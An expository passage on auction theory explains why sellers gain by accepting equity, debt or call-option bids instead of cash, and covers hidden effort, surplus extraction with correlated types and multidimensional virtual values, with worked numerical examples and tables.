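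The losing bid, half of the revenue, is worth 1 if the weaker bidder runs the project and 1.5 if the stronger one does, so the seller cannot treat it as a fixed amount of cash. In the cash auction, the winner pays the amount at which the weaker bidder would break even and keeps the whole difference of 1 between their revenues. In the equity auction, the winner keeps only half of that difference.

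*Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) opens with the same comparison, based on Hansen (1985). Its two bidders expect revenues of $4 million and $3 million from a $1 million investment. The seller gets $2 million in the cash auction and $2.67 million in the equity auction.

The same gap appears on average in another of their examples, where two bidders have revenues uniform on [1, 2] and the cost is 1. The higher revenue wins, so Q(v) = v − 1. In a first-price equity auction, a bidder with revenue v offers to keep the share ln(v)/(v − 1). The rent therefore grows at the rate kQ = ln(v), and adding up gives

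U(v) = v ln(v) − v + 1.

A bidder with revenue 1.8, who would pay at most 0.8 in cash, earns a rent of 0.258, compared with 0.32 in a cash auction. The seller's expected revenue from the two bidders is 0.394, compared with 1/3 in a cash auction.

### Steeper securities leave smaller rents

Equity is one of many ways to pay out of a project's earnings. In the general model of DeMarzo and colleagues, the final payoff of the project is uncertain, and each bidder has a private estimate of its average. A *security* is a rule that specifies what the seller receives for each final payoff. For example:

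- *Debt* promises the seller a fixed sum, or the whole payoff if the project earns less than that.
- *Equity* gives the seller a fixed share of the payoff.
- A *call option* lets the seller take the whole payoff in return for a fixed sum, the strike price, so the seller exercises it only when the payoff is higher. Bidders compete by offering lower strike prices.

One security is *steeper* than another if, whenever some type would pay the same on average with either, types just above it would pay more on average with the first. Call options are steeper than equity, equity is steeper than debt, and cash is the flattest because it costs every type the same.

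The example with revenues of 3 and 2 shows why steepness matters. In a second-price auction, the loser bids a security that would cost the loser exactly their net value. The winner pays with the same security, which costs the winner more the steeper it is. A bidder's rent grows with value at a rate equal to the chance of winning times the share of each extra unit of value that the winner keeps, and a steeper security makes that share smaller. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that, for every combination of types, the steeper of two sets of securities earns the seller more, whether the auction is first-price or second-price.

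They calculated the size of the effect for two bidders and a project that costs 100. Each bidder's net value is uniform between 20 and 110, and the payoff has a volatility of 50%. The highest net value averages 80, so no seller can expect more than that.

| Seller's expected revenue | Cash | Debt | Equity | Call options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 50.00 | 50.05 | 58.65 | 74.53 |
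| Second-price auction | 50.00 | 50.14 | 58.65 | 74.49 |

The choice of security matters far more than the auction format. The two formats raise the same revenue with cash and with equity, but not with debt or call options.

In a second-price auction, the winner doesn't know in advance which security they will pay with, because it depends on the loser's bid. On average, they pay with a mixture. An even mixture of a 40% share and a 60% share is a 50% share, so mixing leaves equity as steep as before. An even mixture of debts of 50 and 100 takes half of every extra unit of payoff between 50 and 100, which makes it steeper than a single debt. The second-price format therefore earns more with debt. Mixing call options makes them flatter, so with call options the first-price format earns more.

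Revenue equivalence thus holds when the permitted securities form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted securities is also permitted. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that all auctions that use the same convex set earn the same revenue on average, provided that the highest type wins, only the winner pays, and the rules treat bidders alike.

These results assume that the seller can commit to accepting only one kind of security. If bidders may offer whatever they like, the seller has to judge each offer by what it suggests about the bidder. A strong bidder can match a weaker bidder's offer more cheaply in cash than in shares, because the same shares cost a strong bidder more than a weak one. DeMarzo and colleagues showed that, under a standard restriction on the seller's beliefs, bidders use the flattest securities available. The seller then earns no more than in a first-price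 auction with cash, or with debt if the bidders have no cash.

### Reducing an equity auction to one private number

So far the project's cost has been public. In a takeover, the buyer's cost includes the value of other uses of its resources, which the seller may not know either. In *Optimal equity auctions with two-dimensional types*, Liu and Bernhardt (2019) let both the revenue v and the cost x be private, with almost any joint distribution, and find the equity auction that earns the seller the most.

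With cash bids, the second private number makes no difference. The bidder's payoff is (v − x)Q − T, so only the net value v − x matters. With equity, the payoff is (vk − x)Q. Here v multiplies kQ while x multiplies Q, so no single private number stands in front of a single quantity. Liu and Bernhardt solve the problem as follows:

1. A bidder knows their own v when choosing a report. Dividing all the payoffs by v therefore doesn't change which report is best.
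2. The divided payoff is (k − r)Q, where r = x/v. This ratio is the *break-even share*, the part of the revenue that the bidder must keep to cover the cost.
3. The private number r now multiplies only Q. The problem looks like procurement from a supplier whose cost is r and whose pay is k, except that both are shares of revenue.
4. The chance of winning therefore cannot rise with r. Writing M(r) for the rent per unit of revenue, and h for the highest possible break-even share, the envelope formula is

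M(r) = M(h) + ∫_r^h Q(s) ds.

5. To get the rent in money, we multiply by v again, so a bidder with revenue v has a rent of vM(r).

A bidder with revenue 4 and cost 2 has the same break-even share as one with revenue 40 and cost 20. In any incentive-compatible equity auction, the two have the same chance of winning and keep the same expected share, except possibly at a few values of r where M has a kink. But the second bidder's project creates ten times as much surplus.

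For the virtual value, let g be the density of r, l its lowest value, and a(r) the average revenue of bidders whose break-even share is close to r. Serving type r leaves rent to all types with lower break-even shares, and each collects it in proportion to their revenue. The virtual value is therefore

φ(r) = (1 − r)a(r) − [∫_l^r a(s)g(s) ds]/g(r).

The first term is the average net value of bidders at r, and the second is the rent. If φ falls as r rises, the seller should give the project to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that virtual value exceeds the seller's own value. The winner keeps the largest share at which they would still have won.

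We can check this against the earlier example, where the cost is 1 and revenue is uniform on [1, 2]. Here r = 1/v, and the formula gives a virtual value of v − 2/v² − 1/2, which is zero at v = 1.45. A seller with a single bidder should therefore ask for 31% of the revenue, which the bidder will accept if their revenue is at least 1.45. This earns the seller 0.294 on average, compared with 0.25 from the best cash price of 0.5.

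### When the virtual value moves the wrong way

In a cash auction, the highest type always has the highest virtual value, because its virtual value equals its value and every lower type's virtual value is below that type's own value. So the virtual value may fall over part of the range of types, but it cannot fall over the whole range.

In an equity auction, a bidder's chance of winning can fall as the project's profit rises, over the whole range of projects. Suppose each bidder is equally likely to have a modest project, with revenue 2 and cost 1, or an ambitious one, with revenue 4 and cost 2.2.

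| | Modest project | Ambitious project |
|---|---|---|
| Net value | 1 | 1.8 |
| Break-even share | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Virtual value with equity | 1 | 1.7 |

The ambitious project is worth more, but its owner needs to keep a larger share to break even. Serving it lets the modest bidder keep an extra 0.05 share of a revenue of 2, which costs the seller only 0.1 in rent, so the ambitious project's virtual value is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. The seller would like to favour the ambitious project, but truthful reporting requires the modest bidder, whose break-even share is lower, to win at least as often.

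Ironing therefore pools the two types, so the seller can't use the bids to choose between them. The seller can do no better than to pick any bidder and ask for 45% of the revenue, the most that both types will accept. This earns 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 on average, however many bidders there are. An ordinary second-price equity auction does worse, because modest bidders outbid ambitious ones.

| Bidders | Second-price equity auction, minimum share 45% | Best equity mechanism | Best cash auction |
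|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.60 |

More competition lowers the seller's revenue in the second-price equity auction, because it makes it less likely that the ambitious project wins.

Liu and Bernhardt proved that this reversal can occur for any distribution of revenues if the cost, which can be small, rises slightly more than in proportion to revenue. The break-even shares of different types are then almost equal, so rents are tiny and the virtual value is close to the net value, which rises with revenue. If only some bidders have this problem, the seller should first hold an auction among the others, with a reserve price equal to what a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the affected bidders would bring, and make that offer only if the auction fails.

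With equity bids, even a seller who cares only about efficiency may have to ignore the bids. In a cash auction, the second-price rule always selects the bidder with the highest net value. In the two-project example, no equity auction can do better than picking a bidder at random.

In the best mechanism, the type that keeps no rent is the one with the highest break-even share. Here, surprisingly, that is the ambitious bidder, who has the most valuable project.

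When net value and cost vary independently, equity groups together bidders who are quite different. In one of the paper's examples, both are uniform on [0, 1], and bidders with a break-even share of 0.2 have the same average net value, 2/3, as bidders with a break-even share of 0.5. This averaging makes net values less spread out, which helps a seller with few bidders set a reserve with less risk of losing the sale, but hurts a seller with many bidders, who would rather find the rare bidder with an exceptional net value. In Liu and Bernhardt's simulations, the best equity auction always beat the best cash auction with one or two bidders. With three or more, the best cash auction did better once private costs varied enough.

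### Why sellers don't take nearly everything

If a winner who keeps a smaller share earns a smaller rent, the seller could leave the winner almost no share. The winner would still have to cover the cost, so the seller would refund most of it. Crémer (1987), in *Auctions with Contingent Payments*, proposed this scheme in response to Hansen.

Suppose the project costs 1 and brings in 3 or 2, and the seller refunds part of the cost in cash before the bidders compete in shares.

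| Refund | Share the winner keeps | Winner's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.95 |

As the refund approaches 1, the seller's gain approaches 2, which is the whole surplus. The envelope formula still holds, but the rent grows at a rate close to zero. Sellers rarely offer refunds this large in practice, and economists have offered two main explanations.

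The refund scheme works because the seller knows the cost. When the seller doesn't, the refund can cause adverse selection. Suppose the weaker bidder's cost is really 0.95 rather than 1. Without a refund, the stronger bidder still wins easily, since they need to keep 33% of the revenue to break even and the weaker bidder needs 47.5%. With a refund of 0.9, the stronger bidder has to cover 0.1 out of a revenue of 3, and the weaker one has to cover 0.05 out of a revenue of 2. The break-even shares fall to 3.3% and 2.5%, so the weaker bidder wins and the seller gains 1.03 instead of 1.58. The refund makes a small difference in cost outweigh a large difference in revenue. In 1987, Samuelson made the related objection that bidders who earn almost nothing whatever they report have little reason to report accurately.

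Che and Kim (2010), in a comment also called *Bidding with Securities*, showed that adverse selection can reverse the ranking by steepness even without refunds. They assume that projects with higher returns need larger investments. Suppose buyer 1 would invest 4 to earn a certain 6, and buyer 2 would invest 1 to earn a certain 2, so their net values are 2 and 1.

| Bidders pay with | Buyer 1's bid | Buyer 2's bid | Winner | Seller's revenue |
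|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or debt | 2 | 1 | Buyer 1 | 1 |
| Equity | 33% | 50% | Buyer 2 | 0.67 |
| Call option (lower strike wins) | 4 | 1 | Buyer 2 | 0 |

With call options, each buyer asks for a strike price that just covers their investment, so the buyer with the smaller investment wins whatever the returns are. Buyer 2 wins at a strike price of 4, but the payoff is only 2, so the seller does not exercise the option.

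If the ratio of cost to net value rises with net value, better bidders offer smaller shares in a second-price equity auction. Any security at least as steep as equity then earns less than cash or debt, and call options earn the least. The result of DeMarzo and colleagues therefore depends on bidders having the same cost. Che and Kim concentrate on the extreme case in which the worst bidder always wins, so their reversal shows when steep securities fail but not how often.

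**Hidden effort.** A winner who keeps 5% of the revenue also has little reason to make the project succeed. Investing 1 would bring the winner only 5% of 3, or 0.15, so if the seller cannot check whether the winner invests, the winner does better to keep the 0.9 refund and invest nothing. DeMarzo and colleagues showed that competition then drives such offers out of the auction, unless every permitted bid includes a refund, in which case nobody invests and the seller loses money. In several US oil lease auctions, companies bid very high royalty rates and then left the fields undeveloped.

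We can work out the best compromise in a simple model. A single bidder's project earns v + e, where v is private and uniform on [0, 1] and e is the bidder's effort, which costs them e²/2. A bidder who keeps a share k chooses e = k and gets kv + k²/2 before any cash payment. The private number v multiplies only k, so the rent grows at the rate kQ and the virtual value is

v + k − k²/2 − k(1 − v).

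This is largest at k = v. A bidder with v = 1 keeps everything and chooses the efficient effort, while a bidder with v = 0.3 keeps 30% and works less. The seller also charges an amount of cash that the payment identity determines.

| Share the bidder keeps | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|
| All of it (a cash sale) | 0.563 |
| None of it | 0.500 |
| k = v | 0.667 |

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, found the same pattern when several agents compete for a contract. In a broad range of cases, the best contract is linear in the outcome, and abler agents keep a larger share of what they add and work closer to the efficient rate. Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, studied firms that know their own expected costs and can invest in lowering them after they win. The best auction in this setting gives the winner a linear contract,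 and the winner's share of any cost overrun depends on the cost it announced. Truthful bidding can be a dominant strategy in this auction.

Extracting the full surplus can also earn the seller less than a cash auction if effort falls. In *Security Bid Auctions for Agency Contracts*, Jun and Wolfstetter (2013) let the winner choose between high and low effort. They proved that a share auction with a cash reward can extract the full surplus if the seller accepts low effort, but not if the seller wants high effort. In one of their settings, high effort adds 3.3 to output and costs 1.5, low effort adds 2 and costs 1, and ability is uniform on [0, 1]. With two bidders, the seller earns at most 1.67 by extracting the full surplus at low effort. A cash auction earns 2.13, even though it leaves the winner a rent, because the winner chooses high effort.

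### Extracting everything with equity and cash together

The adverse selection that ruins a pure equity auction can help the seller if the seller mixes equity with cash. *Rent extraction with securities plus cash* (Liu and Bernhardt, 2021) considers a firm that wants to sell itself. Each potential acquirer has a private stand-alone value x, which it gives up by merging. The merger creates a synergy s(x), which is larger for more valuable acquirers, and the seller knows the function s. If the target is worth nothing on its own, the merged firm is worth v = x + s(x).

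Suppose the winner pays some cash and keeps a share k of the merged firm. If x is higher by one unit, the merged firm is worth 1 + s′(x) more, of which the acquirer keeps k, but the acquirer also gives up one unit more. The rent therefore grows at the rate

[k(1 + s′(x)) − 1] Q(x).

Here the seller can choose k = 1/(1 + s′(x)), which stops the rent from growing with type, and then set the cash payment so that the rent is zero for every type. In a cash auction for an object, no payment could stop the rent from growing while higher types still win.

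In their example, x lies between 1 and 2 and s(x) = 1 + x − 0.1x².

| Stand-alone value | Value of merged firm | Cash payment | Share kept | What the acquirer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.10 | 55.6% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.775 | 1.225 | 58.8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.40 | 62.5% | 2 |

Every acquirer ends up with its stand-alone value, and the seller takes the whole synergy. Lying would leave either type of acquirer worse off. An acquirer with value 2 that posed as one with value 1 would pay 0.30 less in cash but give up a larger share of a valuable company, ending up with 1.94 instead of 2. An acquirer with value 1 that posed as one with value 2 would end up with 0.94 instead of 1.

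For identical bidders with positive synergies, Liu and Bernhardt proved that the seller can extract all the surplus with equity and cash if and only if s is weakly concave, meaning that each extra unit of stand-alone value never adds more synergy than the one before. Each combination of share and cash gives the acquirer a payoff that is a straight line when plotted against the combined firm's value, v + s(v). On the same graph, the acquirer's stand-alone value v is a convex curve when s is concave. The seller offers the lines that touch this curve from below, so each acquirer breaks even on the line meant for its type and cannot gain by choosing another. If s is strictly convex, the curve is concave, and a line that touches it at one type gives higher types a profit.

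The required cash payments are positive for every type if the target's value to an acquirer rises less than proportionally with the acquirer's stand-alone value. This is the same condition under which better bidders offer smaller shares in a pure equity auction.

The scheme needs only one bidder and doesn't rely on correlation between bidders' types. It also avoids two weaknesses of Crémer's scheme, because a bidder who lies and wins loses money, and the winner usually keeps a substantial share. This scheme's main weakness is that a bidder's stand-alone value must reveal the synergy, so each bidder effectively has only one private number. Liu and Bernhardt show that the loss is small if this relationship is slightly uncertain or slightly non-concave, but the 2019 model, in which revenue and cost can vary separately, allows much larger departures from these conditions.

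They argue that the theory fits the evidence on takeovers. Target firms' shares rise by 29% on average, including the rise before the announcement, while acquirers' shares hardly move. The theory also fits Boone and Mulherin's finding that acquisitions involving equity are twice as likely as pure cash ones to have a single bidder. But Liu and Bernhardt's 2019 paper attributes the same finding to the seller's lack of interest in competition when equity bids select bidders badly, so we can't tell from this finding which model is right.

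### Selling control and cash flows to different bidders

The rent depends on how much the winner's private information affects what the winner receives. A seller can reduce this effect without taking equity by letting someone else run the project. Liu and Bernhardt (2025), in *Auctioning control and cash-flow rights separately*, study projects whose earnings depend on every bidder's private signal, but most on the signal of whoever is in control.

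In their two-bidder example, a project earns (t + ρt′)/(1 + ρ), where t is the controller's signal, t′ is the rival's signal and ρ is between 0 and 1. Let ρ = 1/2 and the signals be 0.9 and 0.6. In an ordinary ascending auction, each bidder stays in until the price reaches their signal. The bidder with 0.9 wins and pays 0.6. The project earns 0.8, so the winner keeps 0.2.

Now suppose the highest bidder gets the cash flows but the second-highest gets control. The bids don't change, so the price is still 0.6. The project earns 0.7, and the winner keeps only 0.1 because the winner bears the whole loss from the worse management. The seller then offers the winner control for a fixed extra fee of, say, 0.06. Control is worth 0.1 to the winner, who accepts, so the seller collects 0.66.

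If the signals had been 0.9 and 0.8, control would have been worth only 0.033, so the winner would have declined and the seller would have received 0.8, as in the ordinary auction. The seller therefore never earns less than in the ordinary auction, and sometimes earns more.

The gain arises because the winner's rent grows more slowly with their signal when the rival runs the project. By the envelope formula, the rate is ρ/(1 + ρ), compared with 1/(1 + ρ) when the winner runs it. Liu and Bernhardt extend the result to any number of bidders, to correlated signals and to rules that require the controller to hold a minimum stake. The seller must be able to assign the two rights separately, which Liu and Bernhardt suggest may be possible for a venture capital fund leaving a start-up or for a bankruptcy judge.

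### When both sides work on the project after the sale

In the models of hidden effort above, only the winner's effort mattered. A university that licenses an algorithm may have to keep improving it, and a biotechnology firm that sells a drug compound may have to supply technical data. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, study auctions in which the winner pays cash and a share α of the project's value, and then both sides choose efforts that nobody can write into a contract. The project's value is

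(θ + supporting effort) × pivotal effort,

where θ is the winner's private productivity. The project is worth nothing without the pivotal effort. Each side's effort e costs e²/2.

If the winner is the pivotal side, the winner's rent rises with θ at a rate equal to the chance of winning times (1 − α) times the winner's effort. The problem no longer has the cash-auction form, because the winner adjusts their effort to θ. The seller's effort also depends on what the auction reveals about the winner, so the mechanism has to control that information too. Wang and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound on the seller's profit, then find a mechanism that reaches it.

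In that mechanism, each bidder's *virtual surplus* is the most the seller can expect from them, net of rents and both sides' effort costs, by choosing α for their θ. The bidder with the highest virtual surplus wins, and the mechanism reveals the winner's θ to the seller. The seller takes a smaller share from more productive winners. For example, if θ is uniform on [0, 1], the seller's share is about 58% when θ = 0.5 and 32% when θ = 1. The seller takes a share even from the best type, unlike in the model where only the winner works, because the seller also needs a reason to work.

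When the seller is pivotal, it always takes more than half of the value, and takes all of it from the least productive winners. Wang and colleagues proved that the seller earns more when it is pivotal than when the winner is, whatever the distribution of θ. The extra profit comes from smaller information rents, not from a more valuable project.

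## When the chance of winning no longer fixes the rent

The envelope formula compares a buyer of type v who poses as type r with a buyer whose type really is r. The two win equally often and pay the same amount, but the first values winning by v − r more. Correlated types, interdependent values, several private numbers, risk aversion, information that arrives later and mistaken beliefs each invalidate a different part of this comparison.

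### Correlated types and side bets

If types are correlated, a bidder of type v and a bidder of type r have different beliefs about their rivals' types, so the same report gives them different chances of winning and different expected payments. Myerson's 1981 paper ends with an example in which the seller uses this difference to take the whole surplus.

Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Whatever a bidder's value is, the rival therefore has the same value with probability 2/3. The higher of the two values averages 70, but a second-price auction would earn only 40 on average, because the price is 10 unless both values are 100.

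Myerson's auction uses these rules:

| Reports | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | One bidder at random | The winner pays 100 |
| 100 and 10 | The bidder who reported 100 | The winner pays 100 and the loser pays 30 |
| 10 and 10 | One bidder at random | The seller pays the winner 5 and the loser 15 |

A truthful bidder with value 100 gains nothing in any case. A truthful bidder with value 10 loses 30 with probability 1/3 and gains 15 with probability 2/3, so the average gain is zero. The gain of 15 also holds for the winner, who gets 5 in cash and an object worth 10. The seller's expected revenue is 100/3 + 130/3 − 20/3 = 70, which is the whole surplus.

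A bidder with value 100 expects to gain nothing by reporting 10. The lie gives a one-in-six chance of buying the item for 10, a profit of 90, so its expected gain is 15. But anyone who reports 10 also takes a side bet, paying 30 if the rival reports 100 and receiving 15 if the rival reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on this bet on average. A bidder with value 100 thinks the rival's value is 100 with probability 2/3, and so expects to lose 20 − 5 = 15 on the bet, which cancels the gain.

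The envelope theorem still applies, but the slope of the rent has changed. Write Q(r, v) and T(r, v) for the chance of winning and the payment that type v expects after reporting r. With a continuous range of types, the rent grows at the rate

Q(v, v) + v × ∂Q/∂v − ∂T/∂v,

where the derivatives hold the report fixed and change only the buyer's beliefs. Under independence, the last two terms are zero. Under correlation, the payment rule enters the slope, and the seller can choose payments that cancel the rest of it, much as the right mix of equity and cash did in a takeover.

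### How general the result is

The bet works only if types differ in their beliefs about the rivals. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised the environments in which a seller can earn as much as if they knew every bidder's value. With finitely many types and Bayesian incentive compatibility, the condition is *convex independence*, which means that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

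Suppose a third type of bidder has value 55 and thinks the rival is equally likely to have a value of 10 or 100. Its beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs. If a bet on the rival's report is fair to this middle type, the other two types' expected losses sum to zero, so at least one of them does not lose by taking it. The seller therefore can't design a bet that the middle type accepts and both of the others avoid.

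When convex independence holds, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, describe the construction as follows:

1. For each type t, find a bet z on the rivals' reports that costs t nothing on average and costs every other type something.
2. Charge t its full rent plus α times the bet.
3. Raise α until the bet costs each other type more than it could gain by posing as t.

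The third step always works with finitely many types, but α may have to be huge. In Myerson's example, let ρ be the probability that the rival has the same value, which was 2/3. The bet that just deters a bidder with value 100 has these stakes:

| Chance that the rival has the same value | Payment if the rival reports 100 | Receipt if the rival reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 15 |
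| 0.6 | 54 | 36 |
| 0.51 | 562 | 540 |
| 0.501 | 5,625 | 5,603 |

At exactly 1/2, the two types have the same beliefs about the rival, so no bet can separate them and the chance of winning fixes the rent again. The seller's best choice is then to sell only to bidders with value 100, which earns 75 out of a surplus of 77.5. At 0.501, the seller can in principle take the whole surplus, but bidders who value the object at 10 then stand to lose over five thousand.

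Truthful reporting can even be a dominant strategy. Suppose the seller in the original example runs a second-price auction and adds a charge that depends only on the rival's report, so it doesn't affect what anyone should report. Each bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. On average, the charge costs a bidder with value 10 nothing and costs a bidder with value 100 a total of 30, which is that bidder's rent in the auction.

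McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended this idea to a continuous range of types. The seller charges bidders to enter a game that would otherwise leave them rents, offering a menu of fees that depend on information correlated with their types. Each bidder picks the fee they expect to be lowest. McAfee and Reny found a necessary and sufficient condition, the continuous version of convex independence, under which a finite menu can leave every type with as little rent as the seller likes. They called rents an artifact of assuming independent information. They also showed that two-person bargaining can be efficient under conditions on the correlation, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite had shown that efficiency requires a subsidy when types are independent.

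Bringing rents close to zero is easier than bringing them to zero. Lopomo and colleagues give an example that satisfies McAfee and Reny's condition, yet full extraction fails even with an infinite menu, because no bet singles out certain types at the edge of the range of beliefs. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, describes a related difficulty with one kind of side bet, which pays bidders according to how well their reports predict their rivals' reports. Under a standard quadratic scoring rule, a lie of size h lowers the expected score by an amount proportional to h², while the gain from the lie is often proportional to h. When it is, a bidder still profits from a small enough lie, however heavily the seller weights the score.

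According to *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025), a sufficiently rich correlation also makes almost any allocation rule implementable, so the chance of winning no longer has to rise with the type.

### Why sellers don't extract everything

Nobody runs auctions like the one in Myerson's example. Economists have mostly taken the result as a sign that the model leaves something out, but they disagree about what.

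**Losses and risk.** The bidder with value 10 sometimes pays 30 without getting the object. Myerson calculated that if the seller may never pay money to bidders, the most it can earn is 66⅔, by selling at 100 and keeping the object when both values are 10. The maximum is also 66⅔ if no bidder may ever end up with a loss. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante 2003) credits Robert with the general result that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion.

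*Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) recounts a result of Fu, Liaw, Lu and Tang showing that a seller who holds a signal correlated with the bidders' values can earn more by keeping it private than by publishing it, even when bidders cannot lose money after the fact. The ratio between the two revenues has no upper bound.

**What the seller must know.** The stakes in the table depend on ρ, and a seller who gets ρ slightly wrong will either drive bidders away or fail to deter lying. Brooks and Du (2021) doubt that these mechanisms are practical, both for this reason and because bidders may find them too complicated. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) partly addresses the first problem by showing that a seller who knows only that the true distribution is one of a finite list can use samples from that distribution instead of knowing it exactly. But the bidders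 still need precise beliefs. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lets each type hold a set of beliefs, and finds that full extraction then requires a version of convex independence for sets.

Myerson's auction has another equilibrium in which both bidders always report 10, and the seller gives away the object and 20 in cash. Myerson fixed this by changing the payments. If both bidders report 100, each pays 100. If only one does, that bidder gets the object for free and the other pays 40. If both report 10, each receives 15. A bidder with value 100 who expects the rival to report 10 now prefers to tell the truth.

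**Types that share beliefs.** Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, objected that full extraction through such bets assumes a bidder's beliefs reveal their preferences. In Myerson's example, anyone who thinks the rival has a value of 100 with probability 2/3 must have a value of 100 too.

Suppose instead that a few bidders value the object at 40 but hold the same beliefs as those with value 10. Any bet that is fair to one group is fair to the other. A bidder with value 40 can therefore report 10, break even on the bet on average and win with probability 1/3, for an expected gain of 30 × 1/3 = 10. More generally, among types that share the same beliefs, the two extra terms in the slope vanish and the rent again grows at the rate Q, as in the envelope formula. Correlation therefore helps the seller only between types with different beliefs.

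Whether shared beliefs are common depends on which models one regards as typical. If we fix a finite number of types and choose their joint distribution at random, two types almost never have the same beliefs, so full extraction is almost always possible. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, objected to fixing the number of types, because a modeller who is unsure which of two models is right should also allow mixtures of them. If one model contains types that share beliefs but differ in preferences, so does every mixture that gives it positive weight. Full extraction is therefore the exception in any family of models that is closed under mixing and has at least one member that rules it out.

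### When one bidder's information affects another's value

The envelope formula still holds if a rival's information adds a fixed amount to a bidder's value, because that amount cancels when we compare v with r. If the information multiplies the value instead, the factor doesn't cancel.

Suppose that one buyer has a private v, that an expert has a private signal e, that both are uniform on [0, 1], and that the object is worth v × (1/2 + e) to the buyer. The multiplier averages 1, so v is still the buyer's estimate of the value. A buyer who reports r expects

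v × E[(1/2 + e) q(r, e)] − T(r),

where q(r, e) is the chance of getting the object. The payoff again has the form θA − B, but A is now the average multiplier over the cases in which the buyer wins. The rent depends on when the buyer wins as well as on how often.

The three rules below all give type v the object with probability v.

| The buyer gets the object | Rate at which the rent grows | Rent of type 0.8 |
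|---|---|---|
| when e is below v | v/2 + v²/2 | 0.245 |
| with probability v, whatever e is | v | 0.320 |
| when e is above 1 − v | 3v/2 − v²/2 | 0.395 |

The seller can still use virtual values, which for each pair of reports are (2v − 1)(1/2 + e), the usual virtual value scaled by the multiplier. Payments still follow from the full allocation rule, but the seller needs q(v, e) for every signal because the average Q(v) is no longer enough.

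Interdependence can also make efficiency impossible. In the earlier example from Gershkov and colleagues, each bidder has a signal of 1 or 10 and values the object at their own signal plus twice the other's. When the signals differ, the bidder with signal 1 values the object at 21 and the other values it at 12. Always giving the object to the bidder who values it more would produce an average surplus of 18.75. But a bidder would then win less often with the higher signal, even though that signal makes the object worth more to them, so no payments could make both bidders report truthfully. The best truthful mechanism produces an average surplus of only 16.875.

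### Several private numbers

Suppose a buyer has a separate value for each of two items, so the type is a pair (v₁, v₂). If a report r brings the items with probabilities Q₁(r) and Q₂(r) and requires a payment T(r), the payoff is v₁Q₁(r) + v₂Q₂(r) − T(r). The rent is the highest payoff over all reports. Each report's payoff is linear in the values, so the rent is still convex, and its slope in each value is the chance of getting that item. We can find a type's rent by starting with the lowest type's rent and adding up these slopes along any path between the two types, so the allocation still fixes the payments.

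The step from rents to virtual values fails when a buyer's type has more than one dimension. When the type is a single number, every type above v collects the extra rent from serving v, so we know which types' rents to count in v's virtual value. But a buyer with values (0.8, 0.8) could pose as (0.8, 0.3), (0.3, 0.8) or (0.5, 0.5), and the most tempting of these lies depends on the mechanism, which the seller is still choosing.

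Suppose a buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Selling each item separately at its optimal price of 1/2 earns 0.5 on average. Selling the two only as a pair, at 0.816, earns 0.544. Charging 2/3 for either item or 0.862 for both earns 0.549, the most that any mechanism can earn. At these last prices, a buyer who values each item at 0.45 buys both, although the virtual value for each item on its own is −0.1.

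Rochet and Choné studied this problem for a monopolist in 1998 and found that the seller generally has to pool different types, even when the distribution is well-behaved. With one-dimensional types, pooling was a way to handle irregular distributions. They called the procedure for several dimensions *sweeping*, by analogy with ironing.

Virtual values still exist, but they come out of the solution. Zuo (2017), in *Generalizing Virtual Values to Multidimensional Auctions*, writes the seller's problem for finitely many types as a linear program. Each truthful-reporting constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much revenue the seller would gain if that constraint were slightly looser. Let λ(w, v) be the multiplier on the constraint that stops type w from posing as v. The virtual value of type v for item j is then

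φⱼ(v) = vⱼ − Σ λ(w, v)(wⱼ − vⱼ)/Pr(v),

where the sum runs over all other types w. Zuo proves that every revenue-maximising auction gives each item to a buyer with the highest virtual value for it, provided that value is not negative. For the buyer who values an object at 10 or 16, the multiplier λ(16, 10) is the probability of the high type, and the formula gives the same virtual value as before.

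Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, treat the multipliers as a flow of probability between types. Each type passes on its own probability plus whatever it has received, until the flow leaves the network. Any such flow defines virtual values and an upper limit on revenue. If allocating by those virtual values is truthful and leaves no type with a loss, the mechanism reaches the limit, so it is optimal. One can therefore look for an optimal mechanism by guessing a flow and checking these two conditions.

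Suppose there is one buyer and two items, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, so each of the four types has probability 1/4. Let 1/8 flow from type (2, 2) to each of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 flows from each of those types to (1, 1).

| Type | Virtual value for item 1 | Virtual value for item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

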